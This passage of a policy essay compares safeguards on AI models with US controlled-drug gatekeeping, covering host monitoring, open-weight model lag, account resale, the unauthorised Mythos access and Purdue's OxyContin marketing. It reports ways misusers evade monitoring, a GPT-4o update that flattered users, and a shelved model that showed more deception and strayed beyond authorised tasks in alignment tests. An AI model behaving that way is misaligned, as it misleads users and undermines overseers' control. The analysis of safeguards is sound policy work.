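These reports are good evidence that hosts can detect some misuse and act on it. Closing a ChatGPT account hinders a scam business that uses it every day. But the reports cover only the misuse the companies noticed and chose to describe. Sometimes the first clue comes from outside the model, as when OpenAI found the fake Israeli institute after looking into AI-generated posts on social media. An operation that left no such traces might have lasted longer.

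No verified-access programme has published its rates of error or abuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said what share of applicants they refuse, how many of those refusals were mistakes, or how many approved members they later caught breaking the rules.

The fentanyl programme shows that a lack of reported abuse is weak evidence that none is occurring. Its managers found no improper prescriptions in five years, and the problem was discovered only when the FDA asked for insurance claims, which recorded what patients had received. AI companies have no outside record as complete as insurance claims, but they could hire people to apply with false credentials and publish how many were approved, or let an independent auditor review a random sample of approved accounts.

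### What the gatekeeper can observe

A company that hosts a model can observe far more than any gatekeeper in the drug supply, but there are still things it cannot see.

| Gatekeeper | Can observe | Usually can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | The prescription and the person collecting it | What happens to the pills afterwards |
| Doctor using a state database | Controlled drugs the patient has had from other doctors in the state | Illegal purchases, and prescriptions filled in unconnected states |
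| Drug wholesaler | The size and timing of each pharmacy's orders | The patients |
| AI host | Every request and answer on its own service | Whether the user may test the system in question, and what they ask other companies' models |

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the host can look at a sequence of requests. This is its main advantage, and it lets the host learn more about a user's purpose than a pharmacist can about a customer's. A single question about a flaw in a hospital's software could come from anyone, but a user who then asks how to copy patient records and write a ransom note has made the purpose fairly clear.

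But records help only if someone uses them, as the unused prescription databases showed. Hosts have so many users that software must do most of the reading, so detection depends on how good their classifiers are and how much attention staff give to the alerts. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026), OpenAI's new security model checks in with the company more often when a user asks for something high-risk. Like the broad prescription laws, this doesn't require anyone to become suspicious first.

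A misuser can also split a project among several companies' models, much as some patients crossed a state border. A shared list of banned users would make this harder, but one company's mistake could then shut a legitimate researcher out of every service.

Monitoring reduces users' privacy. *Opioid deprescribing*, a review of opioid policies, notes that prescription databases can strain trust between patients and doctors and leave pain undertreated. Security researchers worry that a host will learn their methods and their clients' weaknesses. In late October OpenAI told members with personal accounts in its lower security tier that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, who leads safety work at OpenAI, told CyberScoop that members could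 still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

In September, van de Meer reported that organisations that had arranged for the host not to keep their data could not join Anthropic's programme, but in October Anthropic began making its exception for internal work. Only organisations with that exception can join on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service for now, because Anthropic requires human review of safety alerts for everyone else and Bedrock does not yet allow it.

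If the host stores nothing, a classifier can still block a dangerous request as it arrives. But staff can't reread a session after an attack, and it is much harder to connect small requests that a user makes weeks apart. The host then depends more on choosing its customers well, which is the part of the job medical gatekeepers have done least reliably.

People who misuse AI can also avoid a host's monitoring by running an open-weight model themselves. Google reported signs that a suspected Chinese espionage group had done this on cloud computers the group had broken into.

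## How long access controls hold against copying, theft and resale

One theft of a model's weights can supply everyone who later wants to misuse that model, because anyone with a copy can run it repeatedly and give copies to others without losing their own. A leak from the legal drug trade does limited damage by comparison, because each pill can be used only once. If thieves take 1 per cent of a factory's output, dealers have only that 1 per cent to sell, and the stolen stock runs out soon after the police stop the thefts.

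Even careful holders may eventually lose a copy. If ten organisations each hold a model's weights and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing them in any year, the chance that all ten keep them safe for five years is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61 per cent. After a theft, a drug regulator can tighten the rules for the next batch, but a developer can tighten them only for its next model.

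Every answer from a copy takes computing time, which the user must buy or steal. Like a pill, and unlike the weights, computing time is used up, but it can be very cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute released in July, gives the cost of a long simulated attack on a computer network. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus models. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

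### The lag of open-weight models

Nobody needs to steal a model if another developer publishes one that is just as good. How long an access control stays effective therefore depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. This lag also sets the length of Toner's adaptation buffer.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The method takes an open-weight model's score and finds the day a closed model first reached it:

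lag today = lag when the weights came out + time since then

On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December another 29 days had passed, so the lag was 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Four other prominent open-weight models were 71 to 175 days behind when they came out.

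The research group Epoch AI has its own general index. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026.

Raschka counted only publicly available closed models, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. This omission is important for access control because the public can't buy the models behind the strictest checks. The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on eight tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

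In cybersecurity the lag seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of hacking ability, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind the estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 in October. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had scored 157 in March and 162 in April, six to seven months earlier.

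This index also includes Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 165 and which Anthropic restricted in April. On this measure, no equally capable model was available to download six months later. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests, so a gap of five points may not mean much.

In AISI's own hacking tests, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months before it. In simulated networks, where a model must plan a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model nearly seven months older. But the networks had no active defenders, and AISI did not tune the open-weight models to get their best performance. AISI also cautions that the result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large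 jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

| Estimate | Field | Closed models in the comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Publicly available | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Frontier models | 4 months on average |
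| *How far behind are open models?* | General | Frontier models | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | Frontier models | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | Frontier models, including the restricted Mythos Preview | 6–7 months |

There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites the non-profit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks in either field.

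The leading open-weight models may still need more hardware than most people own. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year of their release. A group that can rent servers may therefore gain a capability several months before someone with only a home computer.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. According to KrASIA, Z.ai planned to hold back the public release for about two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, so its partners got only a short head start.

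### Imitation from a model's answers

A rival can also copy some of a closed model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends the model many questions and trains another model to imitate its answers. The imitation is usually less capable than the original, but it has none of the original's account checks or outside classifiers. The host can limit how many questions each customer asks, as Shevlane suggested, and can look for accounts whose questions seem designed to produce training data. Anthropic has disrupted at least one attempt to distil its most capable models.

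It isn't clear how much of the open-weight models' progress comes from imitation, but release dates set some limits. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), only 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. If Moonshot used any of Fable 5.1's answers, they could have shaped only the last part of Kimi's training. Answers from older models could have shaped more of it. A developer that wants to slow imitators therefore has to protect its ordinary models as well as its restricted ones.

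### Stolen and resold accounts

Diversion of access to hosted models looks more like diversion of pills. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes an investigation by Okta, a sign-in security company. Some sellers resell access from stolen accounts, while others build up free credits meant for new customers and startups. They charge 70 to 90 per cent less than the official subscription price. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* quotes one seller's rates as 5 to 15 per cent of the normal price per token.

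Okta found nearly 900 active users at that seller, and ITPro reports that the Chinese-language market is larger than the English one. Okta also found thousands of working sign-in tokens for technology and AI services in a single batch of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers. One victim received a $25,000 bill, and another organisation lost almost $1 million before it stopped the fraud.

Anyone in a supported country could buy the models on offer, such as Claude Opus 4.8, directly. Okta does not report anyone reselling a restricted security or biology model. Many buyers just want a lower price, and Okta thinks it highly probable that others are in China, where American companies do not sell access.

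A resold account is still subject to the host's classifiers, but it weakens every control that depends on knowing the customer, including bans. In the earlier example, where monitors caught 5 per cent of dangerous requests, a ban stopped almost everyone who needed 100 answers. An attacker who can buy replacement accounts will get all 100 and lose about five accounts (100 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95), a small expense when accounts are this cheap. Investigators who trace the requests will probably find a reseller or the victim of a theft, and Okta warns that this makes attacks harder to trace to their source.

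Resellers can also help imitators. Every request passes through the reseller's system, and ITPro notes that the reseller can sell this material for distillation. Hundreds of customers asking ordinary questions could together produce a varied training set without any of them behaving suspiciously.

Unlike a drug company, a host can switch off a diverted account as soon as it finds it. It can also make false accounts harder to open. Okta had not seen passkeys, a form of sign-in tied to a user's device, in any of the false sign-ups it tracks, and ITPro reports that Anthropic now asks some new customers for a government ID and a live selfie. These measures take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy, so a host has more reason to require them for restricted models than for a general chatbot.

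### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known failure of access control involved Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the restriction, and had been using the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access when Bloomberg's story came out.

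The group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity work, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating access through a contractor's environment, and The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence of access beyond that environment. The group appears to have used the model without obtaining its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

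David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. Arithmetic supports this. Anthropic later limited its middle tier to 75 people per organisation, and 40 organisations at that limit would have 3,000 users. If each user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach is 7 per cent for a single organisation and 95 per cent across all 40. Lindner also said that China must already have got in, but his only evidence was that a group of hobbyists had done so.

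A programme of this size will therefore probably admit some outsiders, and much depends on how quickly the host notices. The public learned of this breach from journalists, and it is not clear whether Anthropic already knew.

### What attackers used in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has given the clearest official account of which models attackers use. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet observed a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

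The attackers were using software, originally made for authorised security tests, that lets a model carry out an attack step by step. They combined it with what the agency called "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use the most prominent of these programs. That program was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. In August, according to Axios, researchers found that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

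None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and the NCSC said the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The tools worked faster and more thoroughly than a person and cost little to run. For now, they are also easy to detect. The agency thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw, as the title of its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* suggests.

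Some of these attacks probably came from criminals who moved to open-weight models because closed models refused their requests or providers banned their accounts. Resale to customers in China is also a direct response to a restriction, although most of those customers are presumably not criminals.

Low prices explain more of what the NCSC describes. On tasks that both models always solved in AISI's tests, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A criminal who tries the same known weaknesses on thousands of targets has good reason to choose DeepSeek even if Opus never refuses. Attackers who buy resold access to closed models also get a large discount.

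GLM-5.3's weights came out around the start of September, shortly after OpenAI reorganised its security tiers, so either change could have contributed to the rise. OxyContin researchers could compare states with different histories of misuse, but open-weight models became available to anyone in the world at the same time. If cheap supply is the main cause, relaxing the rules on closed models would draw few attackers back to them, and tightening the rules further would stop few of these attacks.

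### Whether the delay made a difference

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that freely available models are now close enough to the frontier to make restrictions on Mythos pointless. The version in Lawfare cites a test of the open-weight Kimi 2.5 against closed models one to two months older. Kimi was competitive on structured hacking tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the ability that most worried Anthropic, so the test only weakly supports the conclusion.

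In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks that if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, there would have been more attacks but no disaster. Lambert considers GLM-5.3 about as capable, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of the destruction some people had predicted. By 30 October, a series of critical flaws in popular software had made Lambert more nervous about this view, but still inclined to hold it.

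The comparison leaves out the repairs made between April and September. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, the companies in Project Glasswing had spent months using Mythos to help repair flaws, whereas a leak in April would have come before those repairs. Lambert's evidence is therefore also consistent with the opposite conclusion, that restricting Mythos worked because defenders used the time. There is no way to test this, and the large backlog of unrepaired open-source flaws is a reason not to give the restriction too much credit.

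A weaker model can also exploit flaws that a stronger one finds. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox repairs into working attacks before users received the update, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The repairs showed where the flaws were, so the model didn't have to discover them. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. Still, restricting the model that finds a flaw protects users only until the repair becomes public, unless they get the update first.

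Frontier models have also improved. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC announced on 1 December that two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, one will be able to do the same by about the middle of 2027.

### Export rules

Governments could try to lengthen the lag by controlling the computing power that developers need to train open-weight models. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips in data centres abroad without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times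 article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

Even if that happened, the gain might be modest, because not all open-weight developers are Chinese. According to Raschka, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. Without Chinese models, the overall open-weight lag that day would have been about six months instead of three. The rule also doesn't affect models people have already downloaded.

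China's proposal would control the models themselves. A draft of 16 October would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover companies that deploy a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners who use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It would write Shevlane's distinction between a tool and information into trade law.

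The draft is much more lenient towards open-weight models. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would give open-source exports a simpler licence. Officials could lengthen the lag considerably by refusing that licence for models with dangerous abilities, since the leading open-weight models are Chinese. If they grant it routinely, the models that are easiest to misuse will continue to leave the country.

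### When the weights need protection

A simple calculation helps to show when better checks on users are enough. Let e be the share of misuse that an access control prevents while no open-weight model has the ability. Let L be the number of months before one does, and H the number of months for which the ability would remain dangerous, which ends when defenders have dealt with it. If misuse is steady, and everyone turned away switches to the open-weight model when it arrives, then for L no greater than H:

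share of misuse prevented = e × L ÷ H

| Change | e | L | H | Misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 6 months | 24 months | 22.5% |
| Much better checks on users | 99% | 6 months | 24 months | 25% |
| Longer lag | 90% | 9 months | 24 months | 34% |
| Faster defences | 90% | 6 months | 12 months | 45% |
| Defences ready when the lag ends | 90% | 6 months | 6 months | 90% |

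With these invented figures, the better checks let through a tenth as many misusers, but the total barely changes. Adding three months of lag has a larger effect on the total, and faster repairs have a larger effect still. If a thief published the weights after one month, the figure in the first row would fall below 4 per cent.

Older open-weight models already write good enough phishing emails, so protecting the newest model's weights does little to prevent phishing. Access control makes more sense for the ability to find unknown flaws in important software, but the developer has to keep the weights secure for at least as long as defenders need to fix those flaws, which might be months for a browser and years for a power station.

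A model that could help someone start an epidemic would remain dangerous for much longer than the present lag, because vaccines and better ventilation could take many years to reach everyone. Strict checks by one company would then prevent only a small share of the misuse unless other developers also kept such models private or removed the ability before publishing them.

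## When the gatekeeper profits from wider use

An AI company that runs its own verified-access programme loses a possible sale each time it turns an applicant away. US drug law reduces this conflict of interest by putting a doctor and a pharmacist, both independent of the manufacturer, between the patient and a dangerous medicine. But the manufacturer can still try to win them over. Purdue Pharma did so for years with OxyContin, a drug in Schedule II, the strictest class for an approved medicine.

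### How Purdue sold a Schedule II drug

Purdue launched OxyContin in January 1996. The Schedule II rules on registration, refills and quotas applied to the drug, but none limited how often a salesperson could visit a doctor or what the salesperson earned.

*OxyContin Abuse and Diversion and Efforts to Address the Problem* (2003), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the sales campaign. Purdue and a partner company had about 600 sales positions for OxyContin in 1996 and more than 1,000 by 2001. Purdue told its representatives to concentrate on doctors who already prescribed a lot of opioids, and they typically called on each one every three or four weeks. In 2001, the average representative earned a salary of $55,000 and a bonus of $71,500. Total bonuses tied to OxyContin grew from about $1 million in 1996 to $40 million in 2001. Purdue did not limit the bonus a representative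 could earn from one doctor's prescribing until 2001, after a federal prosecutor raised the matter. Before then, a representative whose territory included a pill mill could have profited from it.

From 1998, Purdue's representatives also gave doctors coupons for a free first prescription. The coupons at first covered a 30-day supply, which is a long trial for a drug that can cause dependence. Patients had redeemed about 34,000 coupons when Purdue ended the scheme in 2001.

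Purdue told doctors that the risk of addiction was low. In two videos, it said that opioids cause addiction in less than 1 per cent of patients, a figure the FDA considered unsubstantiated. Companies had to send the FDA promotional material when they first used it, but Purdue distributed 15,000 copies of one video without doing so. It submitted a second version in February 2001, but the FDA didn't review it until October 2002, after GAO asked about it.

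In 2007 Purdue admitted that some of its sales staff had told certain doctors in person that OxyContin had less potential for addiction than faster-acting opioids and could help "weed out" drug seekers, according to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia.

Purdue also sponsored training for Walgreens pharmacists from 1997 to 2001. *Retail chain pharmacy opioid dispensing practices*, which draws on company documents, quotes a Purdue email saying that "the last thing we need is a retail pharmacist refusing to fill" a prescription that a representative had worked to generate.

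Between 1997 and 2002, OxyContin prescriptions rose about fourfold for cancer pain and from about 670,000 to 6.2 million a year for other pain. The DEA's production quotas did not prevent this, partly because the agency uses sales data to set them. A company that persuades doctors to prescribe more can therefore raise the limit on its own supply.

Purdue later also used dishonest means to sell more opioids. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, the company admitted in 2020 that it had told the DEA it had an effective programme against diversion while marketing opioids to more than 100 prescribers it had good reason to think were diverting them. It then included those doctors' prescriptions in the figures it gave the DEA to obtain larger quotas. Purdue also admitted paying two doctors to prescribe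 more, disguising the payments as speaking fees, and paying a medical-records software company to recommend its drugs.

This conduct began in May 2007, the month federal prosecutors announced the first guilty plea. The plea cost Purdue over $600 million, less than 2 per cent of its total OxyContin sales, which Marketplace (2017) puts at more than $35 billion.

### States where Purdue expected poor sales

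GAO could not establish whether the growth in sales had increased abuse, because the data on abuse were too poor. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) found a better test. In 1996 five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to write Schedule II prescriptions on triplicate forms, with one copy going to the state. In Purdue's focus groups, doctors from such states disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny, and rarely expected to use OxyContin. The report on the groups recommended that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states".

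Alpert and colleagues measured how the gap in overdose death rates between the five states and the rest of the country changed after the launch, using the same kind of model as the study of the 2010 pill and heroin deaths.

Before 1996, death rates followed similar trends in the triplicate states and the other states, but were higher in the triplicate states. Within a few years of OxyContin's launch, the other states had the higher rates. By 2000, they were receiving about two and a half times as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states.

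| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year in states without triplicate forms | Increase over the rate expected with triplicate forms |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

Alpert and colleagues estimate that the other states would have had 34 per cent fewer overdose deaths over the whole period if they had required the forms when OxyContin was launched. There is evidence against the usual objection that the five states may have differed in some other way. Hydrocodone, an opioid that was mostly in Schedule III and so did not need the form, sold at almost the same rate per person in both groups. Suicides and deaths from alcohol-related liver disease also did not follow the pattern of overdoses.

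It is harder to tell whether the forms or the lack of marketing protected these states, but Alpert and colleagues conclude that marketing was the main cause of the difference. All five states had dropped the forms by 2004, yet their overdose deaths kept growing more slowly. Indiana and Michigan had dropped theirs in 1994, two years before OxyContin's launch, and their deaths rose as fast as in states that had never had them. Purdue sent its representatives to the doctors who already prescribed the most, so states with low early sales continued to get fewer visits. Between 2013 and 2016, drug makers' payments to doctors for promoting OxyContin were still 44 to 71 per cent higher per person in the other states.

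This is more persuasive about why the gap lasted than about how it began. Alpert and colleagues had no state-by-state records of Purdue's early marketing. Indiana and Michigan show that a discontinued form left no lasting protection, but they don't show how a form still in force would have worked against a full sales campaign. The two effects probably reinforced each other, since a rule that made doctors hesitate also made them poor sales prospects.

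In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined*, the economist Kaestner (2023) rejects more of the argument. He considers the evidence "largely uninformative" about OxyContin's role and thinks the drug mattered only as part of a rise in all prescription opioids between 1991 and 2012. Zhang and Guth's estimate that OxyContin made up about a fifth of oxycodone sales, adjusted for strength, gives his view some support.

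As a partial answer, Alpert and colleagues think Purdue's campaign made doctors more willing to prescribe strong opioids in general. Among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes, prescriptions for other oxycodone products also began to rise faster in the states without triplicate forms, but only after 1996. The hydrocodone figures don't fit this explanation well, because a general change in attitudes should have raised hydrocodone sales more in those states too. The study is therefore good evidence that five states avoided a large amount of harm, but weaker evidence about how much of the national epidemic OxyContin caused.

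### Payments to doctors

*Association of Pharmaceutical Industry Marketing of Opioid Products With Mortality* (Hadland, Rivera-Aguirre and colleagues, 2019) covers all opioid makers, county by county. Between August 2013 and December 2015, the companies spent $39.7 million on meals, travel, speaking fees and other marketing to 67,507 doctors. Counties where doctors received more payments had more deaths from prescription opioids a year later. The death rate was 18 per cent higher for each increase of one standard deviation in the number of payments per person.

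The correlation doesn't show that the payments caused the deaths. Purdue sent its sales force to the heaviest prescribers, and if other companies did the same, payments would be concentrated in counties with many opioid prescriptions even if they had no effect on prescribing. Hadland and colleagues adjusted for differences such as income and unemployment, but that can't fully solve this problem. The comparison of triplicate states is stronger evidence because those states had adopted their forms years before OxyContin existed.

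### Abuse deterrence as a selling point

OxyContin's first label stated that its slow release "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue's representatives used this sentence heavily until the FDA removed it in 2001. When Marketplace investigated whether Purdue's marketing department had influenced the wording, Purdue (2017) replied that the FDA had asked for the sentence and that research supported it. FDA officials told GAO that the wording was "unfortunate" but reflected what they knew at the time. They had not realised how easily people could defeat the slow release.

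On either account, the regulator approved a prediction about misuse before the pill went on sale, and sales representatives then repeated that prediction to tens of thousands of doctors as a reason to prescribe it.

Purdue sold its reformulated OxyContin in 2010 as harder to abuse, and this time it had laboratory evidence. It also had a commercial reason for the change. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, a study of the company's internal documents, notes that Purdue had developed the original OxyContin because its older morphine pill was about to lose patent protection. In April 2013, just as a patent on the original OxyContin was expiring, the FDA let Purdue describe the new pill as abuse-deterrent and refused to approve generic copies of the old one, so the safety feature kept cheaper competitors out.

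A profitable safety feature can still be a good one, and misuse of OxyContin did fall. But under this arrangement Purdue gained by making each pill harder to misuse, not by selling fewer pills to people who didn't need them. Doctors might also have taken "abuse-deterrent" to mean less addictive, although patients can become dependent by swallowing the pills as directed.

### Herzberg's case for policing sellers

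In *White Market Drugs*, the historian Herzberg argues that OxyContin repeated an old pattern. He says most Americans who have become addicted to drugs did so in "white markets", where companies legally sold medicines to a mostly white clientele. In his account, the harm grew when companies could promote these drugs freely and eased when governments restrained the sellers. He wants regulators to protect consumers in all drug markets and to give people who are already addicted a safe and reliable supply.

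Spillane, also a historian, agrees in *Two Degrees from Samuel Hopkins Adams* that this is probably better than punishing users but objects that such regulation "has never been that rational". Spillane gives the example of cocaine. Reformers assumed that people didn't know what was in the patent medicines they bought, so a 1906 law required labels to name the cocaine. But many buyers wanted the cocaine, and the labels helped them find it. Something similar may have happened with OxyContin, whose original label warned patients about a way of taking it that would release the whole dose at once. The GAO thought the warning might have taught some people how to misuse the drug.

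Spillane's objection matters for AI because most people who misuse it know what they want. Telling customers more about a model would do little to stop a fraudster. Herzberg's argument applies better to the seller's own conduct, such as whom a company recruits as customers and what it pays its staff to do.

### The incentives of an AI developer

An AI developer is closer to the decision than Purdue was, since it both sells the model and approves the customer. Suppose an approved customer brings a developer $2,000 a year in profit and produces $10,000 a year in total benefit, while a malicious customer would do $1 million of harm. For society, approval is worthwhile if the chance that the applicant is malicious is below 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 per cent. The developer counts only its own profit and the part of the harm that it would pay for through lawsuits, fines or lost business:

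highest acceptable chance of malice = profit ÷ (share of harm borne × harm)

| Share of the harm the developer bears | Highest chance of malice at which approval pays |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

With these invented figures, a developer that bears 5 per cent of the harm is too lax and one that bears half is too strict. A developer may refuse a hundred small security firms that together bring in little money if an attack by one approved customer would cause a scandal. The incentive to be lax is greater with large customers, because a developer may accept a $2 million contract despite a suspicion that would lead it to reject a small applicant.

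The developer also holds the information needed to act on a suspicion. Purdue had used detailed data on each doctor's prescribing to choose sales targets since OxyContin came on the market. In October 2002, it began using the same data to look for improper prescribing. An AI host can likewise identify both its best customers and its most worrying ones from usage records, and some accounts will be both.

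Free credits, like Purdue's coupons, let someone start without paying. OpenAI's credits for defenders and Anthropic's for open-source security also have a public benefit that the coupons lacked, because repaired software protects people who never use the model. These credits may still win customers, since a team that builds its work around one company's model will probably keep paying for it. The greater risk comes from the credits that companies give new customers after few checks, which Okta found resellers collecting.

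### Chatbots that hold attention

With companion chatbots, the person at risk is often the user, as with OxyContin. A company that sells subscriptions or advertising has a reason to keep that person talking.

OpenAI described a mild case in 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users and endorse their doubts and angry impulses. The company had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the training that kept flattery in check. Users in its trials had liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company reversed the update within days, much faster than Purdue made any of its corrections, but did so in response to public complaints.

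Some families have asked the courts to treat such design as a product defect. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go forward because they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the design was defective. Such claims partly avoid Leicht's objection to product rules for general systems, because a court can find fault with a missing age check or a feature that discourages a child from logging off, without judging everything the model can do.

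California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. An earlier draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed those restrictions. The law has the same gap as the rules on OxyContin, because it requires a warning for the user but leaves the company free to design for longer use.

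### Safety claims and the Federal Trade Commission

Companies that sell AI also advertise its safety, and no agency checks those claims beforehand. The FTC can act afterwards against unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and how they make money from users' engagement.

A year later the FTC turned to the safety of the leading models. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that it had issued subpoenas by mid-October, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios,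 the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The FTC has not established that either company did anything wrong. The agency is fairly well suited to this kind of problem because it can compare what a company told customers with what the company knew. It wouldn't have to prove that a model was dangerous, only that a claim about it was misleading in a way that mattered to customers. But enforcement can come late, as it did with Purdue, whose claims about addiction had circulated for about a decade when it first pleaded guilty.

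When a company announces that a model is too good at hacking for general release, it can also be advertising the model to security firms. The warning may still be true, and Mythos did find thousands of flaws. But outsiders have to take the seller's word for it, as Schneier complained of Project Glasswing.

### Models that developers held back

Developers have also given up revenue for safety. Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations, though many more would presumably have paid for it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It reportedly showed more deception in the tests and had more trouble staying within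 authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Purdue's record contains nothing comparable from OxyContin's early years, when it expanded its sales force as reports of abuse came in. AI companies face some of the same incentives, but that doesn't mean they will behave like Purdue. They also have more to lose from a single disaster than Purdue did, since an attack traced to a model could bring new laws within months.

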